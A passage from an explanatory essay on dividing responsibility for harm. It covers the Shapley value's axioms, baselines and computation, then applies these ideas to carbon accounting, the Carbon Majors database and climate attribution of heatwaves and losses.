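- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the harm to be divided, *v*(*N*) − *v*(nobody).
- **Symmetry.** Two agents get equal shares if they would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
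- **Null player.** An agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If we divide two harms separately, an agent's share of the combined harm is the sum of its two shares.

The lake shows why the axioms allow only one division. If a harm occurs only when A and B both act, C gets nothing because it is a null player, A and B get equal shares by symmetry, and efficiency makes each share 1/2. By the same reasoning, a harm that requires all three factories gives each of them 1/3. The loss of the fish is the harm that requires A and B, plus the harm that requires A and C, minus the harm that requires all three. Additivity then gives A 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and gives B and C 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. We can break down any other pattern of harm in this way.

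For causal contribution, the null-player axiom is hard to reject. Ferey and Dehez describe three people who each lean carelessly on Paul's parked car, which rolls off a mountain. Any two of them would have been enough to move it. Smith, who is speeding on a distant highway at the time, is also behaving badly, but he gets no share of the loss of the car. The axiom can still produce abrupt results. B and C would each get 1/6 if A had discharged 79 units into the lake, but they would be null players and get nothing if A had discharged 80.

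Under symmetry, shares depend only on what agents add to the harm. If B and C discharged the same amount but only C knew that the waste was poisonous, they would still get equal shares. Equal shares are right for causal contribution, but few people would blame B and C equally. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) relaxes symmetry by using a *weighted* Shapley value. It relates this value to a procedure, in an American summary of accident law, for dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. With squared harm, for instance, if the larger emitter was more at fault, we could split the 4 units of joint harm 3 to 1, making the shares 7 and 2. Friedenberg and Halpern instead apply the Shapley value to blame directly.

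When there is a threshold, giving an agent more weight because it is more at fault can reduce its share. If we triple B's weight in the lake example, B is assigned three quarters of the harm that requires A and B, and three fifths of the harm that requires all three. Its share is the difference, 3/20, which is less than the 1/6 it had before.

Symmetry also depends on whom we count as an agent. If A were two separate companies discharging 30 units each, the lake would have four identical polluters, any three of which could kill the fish. Each would get 1/4, so A's two halves would together get 1/2 instead of 2/3. If we treated every unit of waste as a separate agent, each would get 1/120, and adding up the units from each factory would give the proportional shares. A company could therefore reduce its Shapley share by reorganising itself, without reducing its discharge.

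Additivity is reasonable for separate bills. If the fish were worth £600, the Shapley shares would be £400, £100 and £100. If removing the waste from the water also cost £1 a unit, the factories would owe another £60, £30 and £30, and adding the two bills seems fair. Additivity is harder to apply when either of two causes could produce the same loss. A hotel might lose its summer guests if the fish die or if the water smells, but it can lose them only once, so adding a bill for each cause would charge the factories twice for the same loss.

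*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an extreme case of the same difficulty. An agent may have some responsibility for a crash, or for the absence of one, but nobody can be responsible for the fact that there will either be a crash or not, because that is certain. Responsibility for "one or the other" is therefore not always the sum of the responsibility for each. This doesn't contradict Shapley's axiom, which is about adding amounts of harm.

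### Must the shares add up?

Efficiency is the most doubtful axiom for responsibility. Heitzig and Hiller imagine two people who shoot a third at the same moment. On some views, including the legal theory of complicity, each is more than half as responsible as a lone shooter would have been. If so, either a group's responsibility can exceed 100%, or it is not the sum of its members' shares.

The objection is strongest when either bullet would have killed. If a second person also fires, the first shooter's conduct, aim and knowledge are the same, and the wound he inflicts is just as deadly. Yet his Shapley value falls from 1 to 1/2, and a third shooter would reduce it to 1/3, so a murderer could lower his share by recruiting others to shoot.

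| Case | All-but-one | Add-one-to-none | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either bullet would have killed | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both bullets were needed | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The two cases are different, but symmetry and efficiency together require the same shares in both. The Shapley value can also give the same shares in different cases when the group is larger. In another of Ferey and Dehez's examples, a bridge can carry anything below 16 units and a train weighs 10. A leaves 6 units of weight on the bridge, and B and C leave 3 each, so the bridge collapses under the train. A's weight was sufficient without the others but not necessary, whereas A's waste in the lake example was necessary but not sufficient. In both examples, the Shapley value assigns 2/3 to A and 1/6 each to B and C.

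So a Shapley share is a poor measure of how responsible someone is for a death. It is easier to defend as a way of dividing a bill, because the cost of the dead fish stays the same however many polluters there were. Ferey and Dehez propose this use, with the example of a wrongdoer who has compensated the victim in full and wants the others to pay their shares. Someone could consistently hold that each shooter is fully responsible for the death and that each should pay half of the compensation.

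### What the baseline does to the shares

So far, all the shares for the lake use a baseline of zero. Suppose instead that A's baseline is a permit for 50 units, or that every factory's baseline is an allowance of 25 units. Each cell of the table gives the shares of A, B and C, in that order.

| Rule | Baseline of zero | A may discharge 50, B and C nothing | Each may discharge 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
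| Proportional to the excess | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 | 7/9, 1/9, 1/9 |
| All-but-one | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Add-one-to-none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

If A gets a permit to discharge 50 units, its Shapley share falls from two thirds to zero, although it still releases half of the waste. With those 50 units already in the lake, 30 more from either B or C are enough to kill the fish, and A's extra 10 never make a difference. If each factory instead has a permit for 25 units, the permitted waste totals 75 units, and 5 more from any factory are enough to kill the fish. A then gets the same Shapley share as B and C, although it exceeds its permit by 35 units and they exceed theirs by 5 each.

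Ferey and Dehez compare what happened with a world in which nobody acted wrongfully, so their baseline depends on what the law permits. Mu and Najib assume that everyone outside a group does whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction on a snowy road and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. The probability of a crash would have been 0.2 if only the first car had braked, 0.6 if only the second had, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had, since both would then have to fail to stop.

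The Shapley value gives the first car ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64 and the second car ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car gets more because braking would have given it the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash even if both cars had braked. If the baseline were staying at home instead of braking, each car would get 1/2, because the crash required both to be on the road.

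Emitters that we can't identify raise a similar problem. Suppose an unknown source adds one unit to the earlier example, in which emitters of 2 and 1 units cause harm equal to the square of total emissions. The two known emitters get 8 and 4 of the 16 units of harm if we treat the source as a third agent, but 10 and 5 if we treat its emissions as part of the background, because they then bear all the harm that their emissions did jointly with the source's. A company that wants a smaller share therefore has a reason to insist that the calculation include every other emitter as an agent.

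### The cost of calculating

A set of *n* agents can form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, counting each single agent and the full set, and calculating the exact Shapley value may require knowing the harm from every group. That means 7 values for three factories, 1,048,575 for 20 factories, and about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ for the 180 producers that Quilcaille and colleagues study. Each value is the answer to a separate counterfactual question. A reader commenting on *An interactive Shapley value explainer* saw the need for these values as the main obstacle to using the method on real problems, since even one can be hard to obtain.

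Mu and Najib's algorithm works through every group in turn and stores only the current result, which saves memory but does not reduce the number of groups. If the agents interact only in pairs, averaging all-but-one and add-one-to-none gives the same answer with much less computation. It needs at most 2*n* + 2 values, or 362 for 180 producers. Identical agents get equal shares by symmetry, so each of the 100 drivers in the earlier pollution example gets 1/100 without any calculation.

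In other cases we can estimate the Shapley value by sampling, as Sempere also notes. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as what an agent can expect to add to a group formed at random. So we can draw a random order, add the agents one at a time, record how much each one raises the harm, and repeat with new random orders. An agent's estimated share is the average amount by which it raised the harm. In any one order these amounts add up to the total harm, so the estimated shares do too.

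With 100 random orders, the estimate of A's share of the lake would typically be wrong by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 orders by about half a point. Small shares need more orders. If an agent tips the balance in only one order out of a thousand, estimating its share to within about a tenth of its true size would take roughly 100,000 orders. For 180 agents, that means about 18 million values, which is a lot of computing but possible if each value takes a fraction of a second. Smooth harms need fewer orders, because what an agent adds varies less from one order to the next.

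Sampling reduces the number of counterfactual questions, but we still have to answer the rest. An investigator can sometimes do this by rerunning a group of AI agents with one of them removed. Climate scientists can't rerun the twentieth century without a particular oil company, so they have to calculate what would have happened with a model.

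## Deciding whose emissions are whose

To remove an oil company from a climate model, researchers first have to decide which emissions belong to it. This was easy in the lake example because each factory's waste came out of its own pipe. But several companies and countries usually contribute to a given tonne of carbon dioxide, and different accounting rules assign it to different ones.

### One tonne in four ledgers

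Suppose a company pumps two and a half barrels of oil in Saudi Arabia, a refinery in India turns them into fuel, a factory in China burns the fuel to make floor tiles, and a household in Germany buys the tiles. Burning the fuel releases about one tonne of carbon dioxide. Refining and shipping also release carbon dioxide, but we will follow only this tonne.

*Territorial* accounting assigns the tonne to China, where it entered the air. *Consumption-based* accounting assigns it to Germany, where the final buyer of the tiles is. *Extraction-based* accounting assigns it to Saudi Arabia, where the carbon came out of the ground, or to the oil company. *Income-based* accounting divides it among those who earned money by making the emission possible, including the emitter's own workers and owners. If the factory spends €60 of every €100 it receives for its tiles on its own wages and profits, with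 €30 going to the oil company and €10 to the refinery, then this method assigns 60% of the tonne to the factory's workers and owners, 30% to the oil company and 10% to the refinery.

| Rule | Saudi Arabia | India | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Consumption-based | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extraction-based | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income-based | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

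Governments use the territorial rule when they report to the United Nations. It needs little more than records of the fuel burned in each country, and it covers the activities a government can most easily regulate. But Germany could lower its territorial figure by closing a tile factory and importing the tiles instead. Consumption-based accounting would count the emissions from making those imported tiles as Germany's, but it requires much more estimation. Statisticians have to trace emissions through tables of what each industry buys from every other, and these tables usually treat tiles from an efficient factory and a wasteful one as the same product.

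Each ledger counts the tonne once. Adding the four ledgers together would turn it into four tonnes.

### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Company reports are designed to count the same tonne of emissions more than once. Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a reporting standard that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as the tile factory's kiln. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam that the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the chain, from those of suppliers to those of customers using the product.

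Our tonne is scope 1 for the tile factory. It is scope 3 for the oil company and the refinery, because the factory burned their product, and for the German shop that sold the tiles. The same tonne appears in all four reports, so they add up to four tonnes. If the kiln had run on electricity from an oil-fired power station, the tonne would be scope 1 for the power station and scope 2 for the factory, and it would appear in five reports.

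Counting the same tonne for several companies is harmless if the aim is to show each company which emissions it could help to cut. It also has a philosophical defence in *Omitting to Emit* (Eriksson, 2019), a thesis on supply chains, which argues that suppliers, retailers and consumers jointly cause a product's emissions because the emissions depend on what all of them do. If a tonne would not have been emitted without each of the oil company, the refinery, the factory and the shop, all-but-one would assign a full tonne to each, and the Shapley value would assign a quarter. Counting four full tonnes may be acceptable when we ask who should have acted differently, but dividing the cost of the damage requires a single set of accounts that counts each tonne once, or a rule for splitting the tonne.

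### The Carbon Majors database

The best-known extraction-based ledger is the Carbon Majors database. Heede (2013) published the first version, which covered 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement, in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*.

Heede collected production figures from annual reports, regulatory filings and company histories, the earliest from 1854. He subtracted the share of each fuel that was never burned. This was almost nothing for coal but about 8% for oil, some of which becomes plastics, lubricants and road surfaces. He then multiplied the rest by an *emission factor*, the carbon dioxide released per unit of fuel. For coal, this ranges from 1.2 to 2.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne burned, because lignite is about 33% carbon and anthracite about 72%. Finally, he added emissions from the companies' own operations, such as gas flaring and leaked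 methane.

The research group InfluenceMap, which now maintains the database, counts only the fuel that each company produced itself. It excludes crude oil bought for refining and gas bought for resale, so it would not assign our tonne to the Indian refinery. Joint ventures are harder to assign because some state oil companies report everything produced in their territory, including their foreign partners' share. Heede had to estimate the split from whatever ownership records were public.

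InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces 1,436 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases emitted since 1854 to 178 producers. The carbon dioxide in that total equals 70% of all fossil fuel and cement emissions since 1750. In 2024, 32 companies accounted for more than half of the world's fossil fuel and cement carbon dioxide. Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the products (one category of scope 3), and the rest come from the producers' own operations (scope 1).

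Heede's *Supplementary materials* (2013) explain that the database's threshold of 8 million tonnes of carbon a year, or about 29 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, kept the list manageable but excluded thousands of smaller companies. The database also leaves out farming and deforestation, which is why the 180 producers studied by Quilcaille and colleagues account for 75% of fossil fuel and cement carbon dioxide since 1850 but only 57% of all carbon dioxide from human activity. Many early production records are lost, and the first version had almost no cement data from before 1990.

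These gaps make the totals too low, but the methane estimates for a particular company can be too high or too low. Heede assumed that every coal company dug 60% of its coal underground and 40% from open pits, although the standard methane rate is 16 times higher underground. At those rates, his method assigns a company with only open pits ten times as much methane as it should. The totals for each fuel are more reliable, since they were within about 3% of independent global estimates for 1980 to 2010.

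In the database, a company that buys another company takes on its past emissions, but a company that buys a single oilfield takes on only the emissions from what the field produces afterwards. So the form of a deal can decide who is held responsible for decades of emissions. The largest historical entry, with 6.5% of the world total, is the Soviet Union, which no longer exists.

### Which country comes first?

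Countries rank differently depending on the measure. In this table, the current shares come from *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The figures per head combine those shares with current populations and the 38.2 billion tonnes projected in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The last column comes from *High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide* (Schöngart, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025). In that column, 1 means that a region's share of the warming since 1990 equals its share of the world's population.

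| | Share of fossil carbon dioxide, 2026 | Tonnes per head, 2026 | Warming per head since 1990, consumption-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | about 9 | 1.0 |
| United States | 13% | about 14 | 5.5 |
| India | 8% | about 2 | 0.3 |
| European Union | 6% | about 5 | 2.8 |

China has by far the highest current emissions, but the United States has the highest emissions per head on both measures. The European Union has the smallest current share of the four but overtakes China in the last column, partly because Europeans import goods made elsewhere and partly because Europe's emissions were higher in the 1990s and China's were much lower. The table does not show how much each contributes.

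The choice of gases matters less, but it still makes some difference. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) reports shares of all greenhouse gases of 29.5% for China, 11.1% for the United States and 8.3% for India. On that measure, India is less than 3 percentage points behind the United States, instead of 5.

Shares of cumulative emissions depend heavily on the start date. Since 1850, the United States has released roughly a quarter of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, while China and the present members of the European Union have released about a sixth each. Since 1990, China has released the most, at more than a fifth, followed by the United States at a little less than a fifth and the European Union at about a tenth.

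Countries have therefore disputed the start date in climate negotiations. Before the 1997 Kyoto climate conference, Brazil proposed dividing the burden of action according to how much warming each country's historical emissions had caused. According to Heede, industrialised countries replied that they could not be held responsible for emissions before 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change issued its first warning. Heede objects that scientists had published warnings since the 1960s. Ignorance might excuse early emitters from blame, but it does not reduce the warming they caused.

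Company rankings also depend on the period counted. InfluenceMap ranks Chevron fourth and ExxonMobil fifth in emissions over the whole record, but fifteenth and thirteenth for 2024 alone. The ten companies with the largest emissions in 2024 are all wholly or mostly state-owned.

Even the totals for past years are still being revised. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the global budget raised its estimates of historical fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because researchers now think that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than previously estimated. That annual increase is about four fifths of the carbon dioxide traced to Shell for 2024.

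### Rich people instead of rich countries

National averages hide large differences between citizens. Schöngart and colleagues started with estimates of each income group's emissions from 1990 to 2019. These estimates assign most emissions to consumers, but those from building productive capital, such as new factories, to the firms' owners. Schöngart and colleagues then subtracted one group's emissions from the historical record and ran a simple climate model 600 times to see how much cooler 2020 would have been. A second model converted the results into monthly temperature and rainfall across the world.

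The world warmed by 0.61 degrees between 1990 and 2020. The study attributes the following amounts to the richest groups, each of which includes the smaller ones below it:

| Group | Warming | Share of the increase | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 0.40 degrees | 65% | 6.5 |
| Richest 1% | 0.12 degrees | 20% | 20 |
| Richest 0.1% | 0.05 degrees | 8% | 77 |

The world would have warmed by 2.9 degrees since 1990 if everyone had emitted like the richest 10%, and very little if everyone had emitted like the poorest half. Months so hot that they occurred once a century before industrialisation have become more frequent. The richest 10% contributed about 7 times their equal share of that increase, and the richest 1% about 26 times. For droughts in the Amazon, the figures were about 6 and 17 times.

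The national results complicate the ranking of countries. India's average is 0.3 times an equal share, but the figure for its richest 10% is 1.2. For the richest 10% in China it is 4, and for the richest 10% in the United States it is 17.

The 65% figure comes from the all-but-one method, under which shares need not add up to 100%. Each rich group's share of the warming is about a fifth higher than its share of emissions. Since the main estimate assumes the same mix of gases for everyone, the whole population's shares would add up to roughly 120%. The likely reason is that if nobody had emitted anything after 1990, much of the methane already in the air would have broken down, and 2020 would have been cooler than 1990.

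The results for the very rich also depend on who is held responsible for the emissions from an investment. The contributions of the richest 1% to heat and drought abroad come mainly from what they own rather than what they consume. If we assigned emissions like those from building the tile factory to the people who buy the products, the shares of the very rich would fall, perhaps by a lot. The richest 10% are also not a fixed set of people who could be billed, because the group's membership changes over the thirty years. Schöngart and colleagues acknowledge that their method involves value judgements and do not claim to assign full responsibility for the damage.

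### Producers or users?

Extraction-based and consumption-based accounting put our tonne at opposite ends of the chain, and people argue over which end should carry it.

Those who favour assigning emissions to producers point to control, profit and knowledge. A few dozen boards and ministries decide whether to open new fields and mines, whereas a tenant with an oil boiler may have no say in how the flat is heated. Heede argues that producers, their investors and the states behind them have gained considerable wealth from fossil fuels and so have an ethical obligation to help. Large producers could afford to study how their products affected the climate, and InfluenceMap notes that American states, cities and tribes are using internal company records in lawsuits over climate damage and fraud.

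The reply is that companies extract oil because people want to burn it. Users gain warmth, transport and cheap goods, and many of them have known about climate change for decades too. A producer's control and knowledge are reasons to blame it more, but they do not show that the whole tonne of emissions is its causal contribution. Quilcaille and colleagues assign producers the emissions from the full chain of their products and call this a modelling choice that leaves wider questions of responsibility open.

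Producers also defend themselves by saying that if they had left the oil in the ground, somebody else would have supplied it. Thompson rejected this excuse when officials made it. It also fails as a denial of causation. The Halpern–Pearl definition still counts the actual supplier as a cause, because the rival's oil stayed in the ground, just as Billy's stone never hit an intact bottle.

The defence has some force as a claim about how much difference the producer made. When a producer withholds a barrel, the price rises slightly, so other producers pump more and users buy less. Suppose rivals replace 0.6 of the barrel and users give up the other 0.4. Withholding the barrel then prevents only 0.4 of its emissions. But if a user gives up a barrel instead, the price falls slightly, other users buy an extra 0.4, and production drops by 0.6.

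In general, if a small change in price alters supply by *s* barrels and demand by *d*, then for each barrel forgone, the producer's restraint saves *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a barrel and the user's saves *s*/(*s* + *d*). The more easily rivals can replace a producer's oil, the less the producer's restraint achieves and the more the user's does. Because the two fractions add up to 1, the producer and the user cannot both excuse themselves by saying that others would supply or burn the oil instead. This result holds for small changes in a competitive market, but it could fail if a cartel adjusted its output to defend a price.

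Events in 2026 suggest that other suppliers do not fully replace lost oil, at least in the short run. After the conflict in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the Global Carbon Project projected a 1.9% fall in oil emissions for the year, which would be hard to explain if other suppliers had replaced all the missing oil. However, a blocked strait affects many producers at once and gives rivals little time to drill, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if one company slowly wound down. How users respond also depends on their governments. CSIRO notes that India and Japan fix the price of road fuel, and the disruption did not directly reduce road-transport emissions in either country.

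Charging producers also raises a problem of fairness between countries. State-owned companies accounted for more than half of the world's fossil fuel and cement carbon dioxide in 2024, and investor-owned companies for less than a quarter. The second-largest producer that year was Coal India, which is mostly owned by the Indian government. Indians emit about two tonnes each a year on average. Charging by extraction would pass part of the cost of climate change on to them, even though they would owe less per person than people in almost any other large economy if charged by consumption.

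## Tracing emissions to warming, heatwaves and economic loss

Accounts of emissions record only how much greenhouse gas each country or company released. To learn the effects of those emissions, scientists trace a chain of causes. Emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, which warms the planet. Warming brings hotter heatwaves and heavier rain, which cause losses. Researchers call a study that covers the whole chain for a named emitter an *end-to-end attribution*.

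### Sharing duties by warming

Brazil's 1997 proposal to divide the burden of action according to how much warming each country had caused relied on the early part of this chain. It would have given a larger share to countries such as Britain, which began burning coal on a large scale early, than a rule based on emissions in the 1990s. The Kyoto Protocol did not include the formula, but governments asked the climate treaty's scientific advisers to study it.

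Attribution is difficult partly because each extra unit of carbon dioxide in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. The heating effect is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the concentration. Suppose two countries each added 70 parts per million to a pre-industrial level of 280, for a total of 420. The heating effect is then proportional to ln(420/280), or 0.405. If only one country had emitted, it would be proportional to ln(350/280), or 0.223.

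Removing one country therefore lowers the effect by 45%, while adding one country alone produces 55% of it. The two countries' shares add up to 90% under the first method (all-but-one) and 110% under the second (add-one-to-none). If we instead assigned shares in the order the countries emitted, the earlier country would get 55% and the later one 45% for the same amount of gas. Cathy Trudinger and Ian Enting compared rules of this kind for the Brazilian proposal in 2005 and found that, because the physics is non-linear, a country's share depends on the division rule as well as on its emissions.

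For carbon dioxide, the disagreement is smaller than this example suggests, because another effect works in the opposite direction. As the oceans and land take up carbon, they absorb a smaller fraction of each further tonne, so later tonnes raise the atmospheric concentration more. The two effects nearly cancel, so warming is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates about 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

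We can use that figure to roughly estimate national contributions. People have released about 1,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1850. The United States released about a quarter of that, which implies about 0.2 degrees of warming. China and the European Union each released about a sixth, which implies about 0.14 degrees each. These estimates leave out methane and deforestation, so they understate the contribution of countries that have cleared a lot of forest, including Brazil.

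### From emissions to global temperature

Adding about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air raises its concentration by one part per million, but less than half of what people emit stays there. Scientists therefore need a model of both the carbon cycle and the climate to find out how much warming one emitter caused. Full climate models are too slow to rerun for every company, so researchers use *reduced-complexity models*, which reproduce the global behaviour of the full models with far fewer equations.

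Quilcaille and colleagues used a climate model called OSCAR. They worked out what emissions would produce the observed concentrations and ran the model with those emissions as a control. Then, for each of the 180 carbon majors, they subtracted that producer's carbon dioxide and methane emissions and ran the model again. The difference between the two runs is the warming they trace to the producer. They repeated this with 2,400 combinations of assumptions and gave more weight to those that matched observations.

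They estimate that the world was about 1.30 degrees warmer in 2023 than in 1850–1900. They trace 0.67 degrees of this to the 180 majors, including 0.33 degrees from the 14 largest. The remaining 0.63 degrees comes from farming, deforestation, other gases and pollutants, and fossil fuels that the database doesn't cover.

The figure of 0.67 degrees excludes the cooling caused by fine particles from burning fuel. Including it would lower the fossil fuel sector's contribution by about 10%. Quilcaille and colleagues left it out because the cooling is local or regional and depends on which filters the fuel's users have fitted, while the fuel itself is traded worldwide.

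The most certain step is the one from emissions to warming. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) used the FaIR climate model to calculate average human-caused warming of 1.05°C for 2010–2019, close to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of 1.07°C. The paper's likely range, 0.89 to 1.23°C, is fairly wide, but much of that uncertainty is about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, every emitter's contribution rises together, so we know an emitter's share of the warming better than its contribution in degrees.

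### From global temperature to a heatwave

A warmer planet can affect the weather in a particular place and week in different ways, so scientists compare how likely an event is in today's climate with how likely it would be without the warming. The *probability ratio* is the first probability divided by the second. Scientists also estimate the change in intensity, which is how much cooler an equally rare event would have been without the warming.

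Quilcaille and colleagues took the heatwaves they studied from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, which lists 226 for 2000 to 2023. Each one killed people, did serious economic damage, or led a government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. The list depends heavily on which countries report, and only nine of the heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean.

For each heatwave, they averaged the temperature over the affected region and the reported dates, and calculated the same average for every other year on record. They then fitted a *generalised extreme value distribution*, a type of curve that statisticians use for rare high values. Its *location* μ says where the curve sits, its *scale* σ says how spread out it is, and its *shape* ξ says how quickly the chance of very high values falls away. The location rises in proportion to global warming *G*, while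 the scale and shape stay the same. The probability of exceeding a temperature *u* is:

P(T > u) = 1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(u − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)), where μ = μ₀ + μ₁G

Suppose that a region had a location of 30 degrees before industrialisation, that the scale is 1 and the shape −0.2, and that warming has raised the location to 32. The formula gives these results:

| Temperature exceeded | Chance per year before | Chance per year now | Probability ratio |
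|---|---|---|---|
| 33 degrees | 1 in 98 | 1 in 3.6 | 27 |
| 34 degrees | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 13 | 234 |
| 35 degrees | none | 1 in 98 | infinite |

Warming added 2 degrees in every row, but the ratio rises from 27 to infinity. With a negative shape, the curve has an upper limit, which was 35 degrees in the old climate and is 37 now. Near the old limit, a small difference in the heatwave's temperature or in the fitted curve greatly changes the ratio.

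Quilcaille and colleagues repeated the fit with a second set of temperature records and with up to ten climate models per heatwave. They dropped 13 heatwaves, leaving 213. The curve fitted nine of the 13 badly, eight of them in India. For three others, global temperature did not predict local temperature reliably enough, and for the last one, the emitters' contributions did not add up to the total.

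Climate change made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. The probability rose least for a heatwave in India in May 2006, which became 22% more likely. The typical heatwave of 2000–2009 was about 20 times more likely than it would have been in 1850–1900, and the typical heatwave of 2010–2019 was about 200 times more likely.

The estimated changes in temperature are more reliable than the largest probability ratios. For the part of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave that struck the United States, one set of records gives an increase of 4.4 degrees, and all the evidence together gives 3.1, with a range of 1.4 to 5.1. An earlier study put the increase at 2.0 degrees. By all three estimates, warming made the heatwave considerably hotter. The best estimate of the probability ratio, however, is more than 10,000, while the lower end of its range is 7. The best estimate is also that 55 of the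 213 heatwaves became at least 10,000 times more likely, but the confidence interval runs from 7 to 158.

Quilcaille and colleagues combined each producer's contribution to global warming with the fitted curves to divide these effects among producers. Climate change made the median heatwave of 2010–2019 1.68 degrees hotter. They trace 0.47 degrees of that to the 14 largest producers and 0.38 to the other 166. No single producer added more than 0.18 degrees to any heatwave.

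### Sixteen heatwaves and the smallest producer

Quilcaille and colleagues calculate that emissions from Elgaugol, a Russian coal company and the smallest emitter of the 180 producers, made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, and that emissions from the former Soviet Union, the largest emitter, did the same for 53. They conclude that the emissions of one such producer alone would have made possible heatwaves that were otherwise virtually impossible.

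To calculate these numbers, we divide the part of today's probability that we trace to the emitter by the pre-industrial probability, then add 1. For example, a heatwave might have had a one in a billion chance of occurring in any year before industrialisation and a 1 in 50 chance now. If we trace 0.05% of today's probability to a small emitter, its contribution is 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the pre-industrial probability, so the emitter's ratio is about 10,000, even though 99.95% of today's probability comes from elsewhere.

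The conclusion about what one producer could do alone does not follow, because the study averages the all-but-one and add-one-to-none results. In our example, the average is 0.05% because removing the emitter from today's world lowers the probability by 0.1%, while adding it alone to the old climate makes almost no difference. If each small step of warming multiplies the probability by the same factor, the emitter alone would have raised the chance from 1 in a billion to 1.001 in a billion. Removing it from today's world would lower the chance from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 50.05, so neither change turns an impossible heatwave into a possible one.

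The ratio is so large because it divides an emitter's contribution to an event's probability in the current climate, which thousands of other emitters helped to warm, by the event's probability in the pre-industrial climate. It can be even larger when the pre-industrial probability is below one in a billion, the minimum that Quilcaille and colleagues set for an event's probability in the climate in which it happened.

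The broader point that small producers matter is sound. Together, the 166 smaller majors caused about as much warming as the 14 largest, so a policy that ignored them would miss about half of the majors' contribution. But the figure of 16 heatwaves doesn't measure Elgaugol's share of the warming, the heatwaves or the economic loss.

A newer study makes the comparison easier to interpret. Christopher Callahan, an Earth-system scientist at Indiana University, published it in *Earth's Future* in August 2026. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he used more than 150 simulations from eight climate models to estimate how the odds of extreme heat and rain change with carbon dioxide, then applied that relationship to the emissions of particular producers and countries. His method needs little more than an emitter's cumulative emissions, whereas earlier studies linked several models together and could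 take months of computing.

According to AGU's *Here's how much major emitters have raised the risk of extreme weather* (2026), the ten highest-emitting private producers together made the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave 31% more likely and Pakistan's extreme 2022 rain 7% more likely. The study also estimates that emissions from the United States up to 2020 raised the odds of the most extreme heat recorded since then by 50% across a third of the world.

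Most of the difference between an increase of 31% and the ratios in the thousands for single companies can come from the choice of comparison. Callahan asked what would have happened without the producers' emissions, with everyone else's still in the air. Suppose a group of producers made the 1-in-50 heatwave in our example 31% more likely. Without them, its probability would have been about 1 in 65. The formula that Quilcaille and colleagues used gives a ratio of more than two million for the same group.

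Linking one company to one person's loss requires a step beyond the published figures from Callahan's study. Those figures describe the odds of heat and rain, and the Pacific Northwest figure is for ten companies combined, though CleanTechnica (2026) suggested that the study might supply the proof that the oil industry's lawyers say is missing.

### Multiplying a risk by a bill

The simplest way to attribute losses from a heatwave or storm to warming uses the *fraction of attributable risk*. This is the share of the event's current probability that is due to warming, or 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the probability ratio. If warming has tripled the chance of a flood, the fraction is two thirds. A ratio of 20 gives 95%, a ratio of 200 gives 99.5%, and larger ratios barely change the fraction.

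Callahan and Mankin trace the use of this fraction in liability to a 2003 article by the physicist Myles Allen. Allen proposed that if warming has tripled the risk of a flood, those who contributed to the warming would be liable for two thirds of the harm, in proportion to their contributions. This makes sense as a way to divide risk, but problems arise when someone multiplies the fraction by the cost of a particular disaster.

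Frame, Wehner and colleagues (2020), in *The economic costs of Hurricane Harvey attributable to climate change*, put their best estimate of climate change's share of the risk of rain as heavy as Harvey brought to Houston in 2017 at three quarters, and probably at least a third. Harvey did about $90 billion of damage, so they attributed $67 billion of it to climate change, with a likely minimum of $30 billion.

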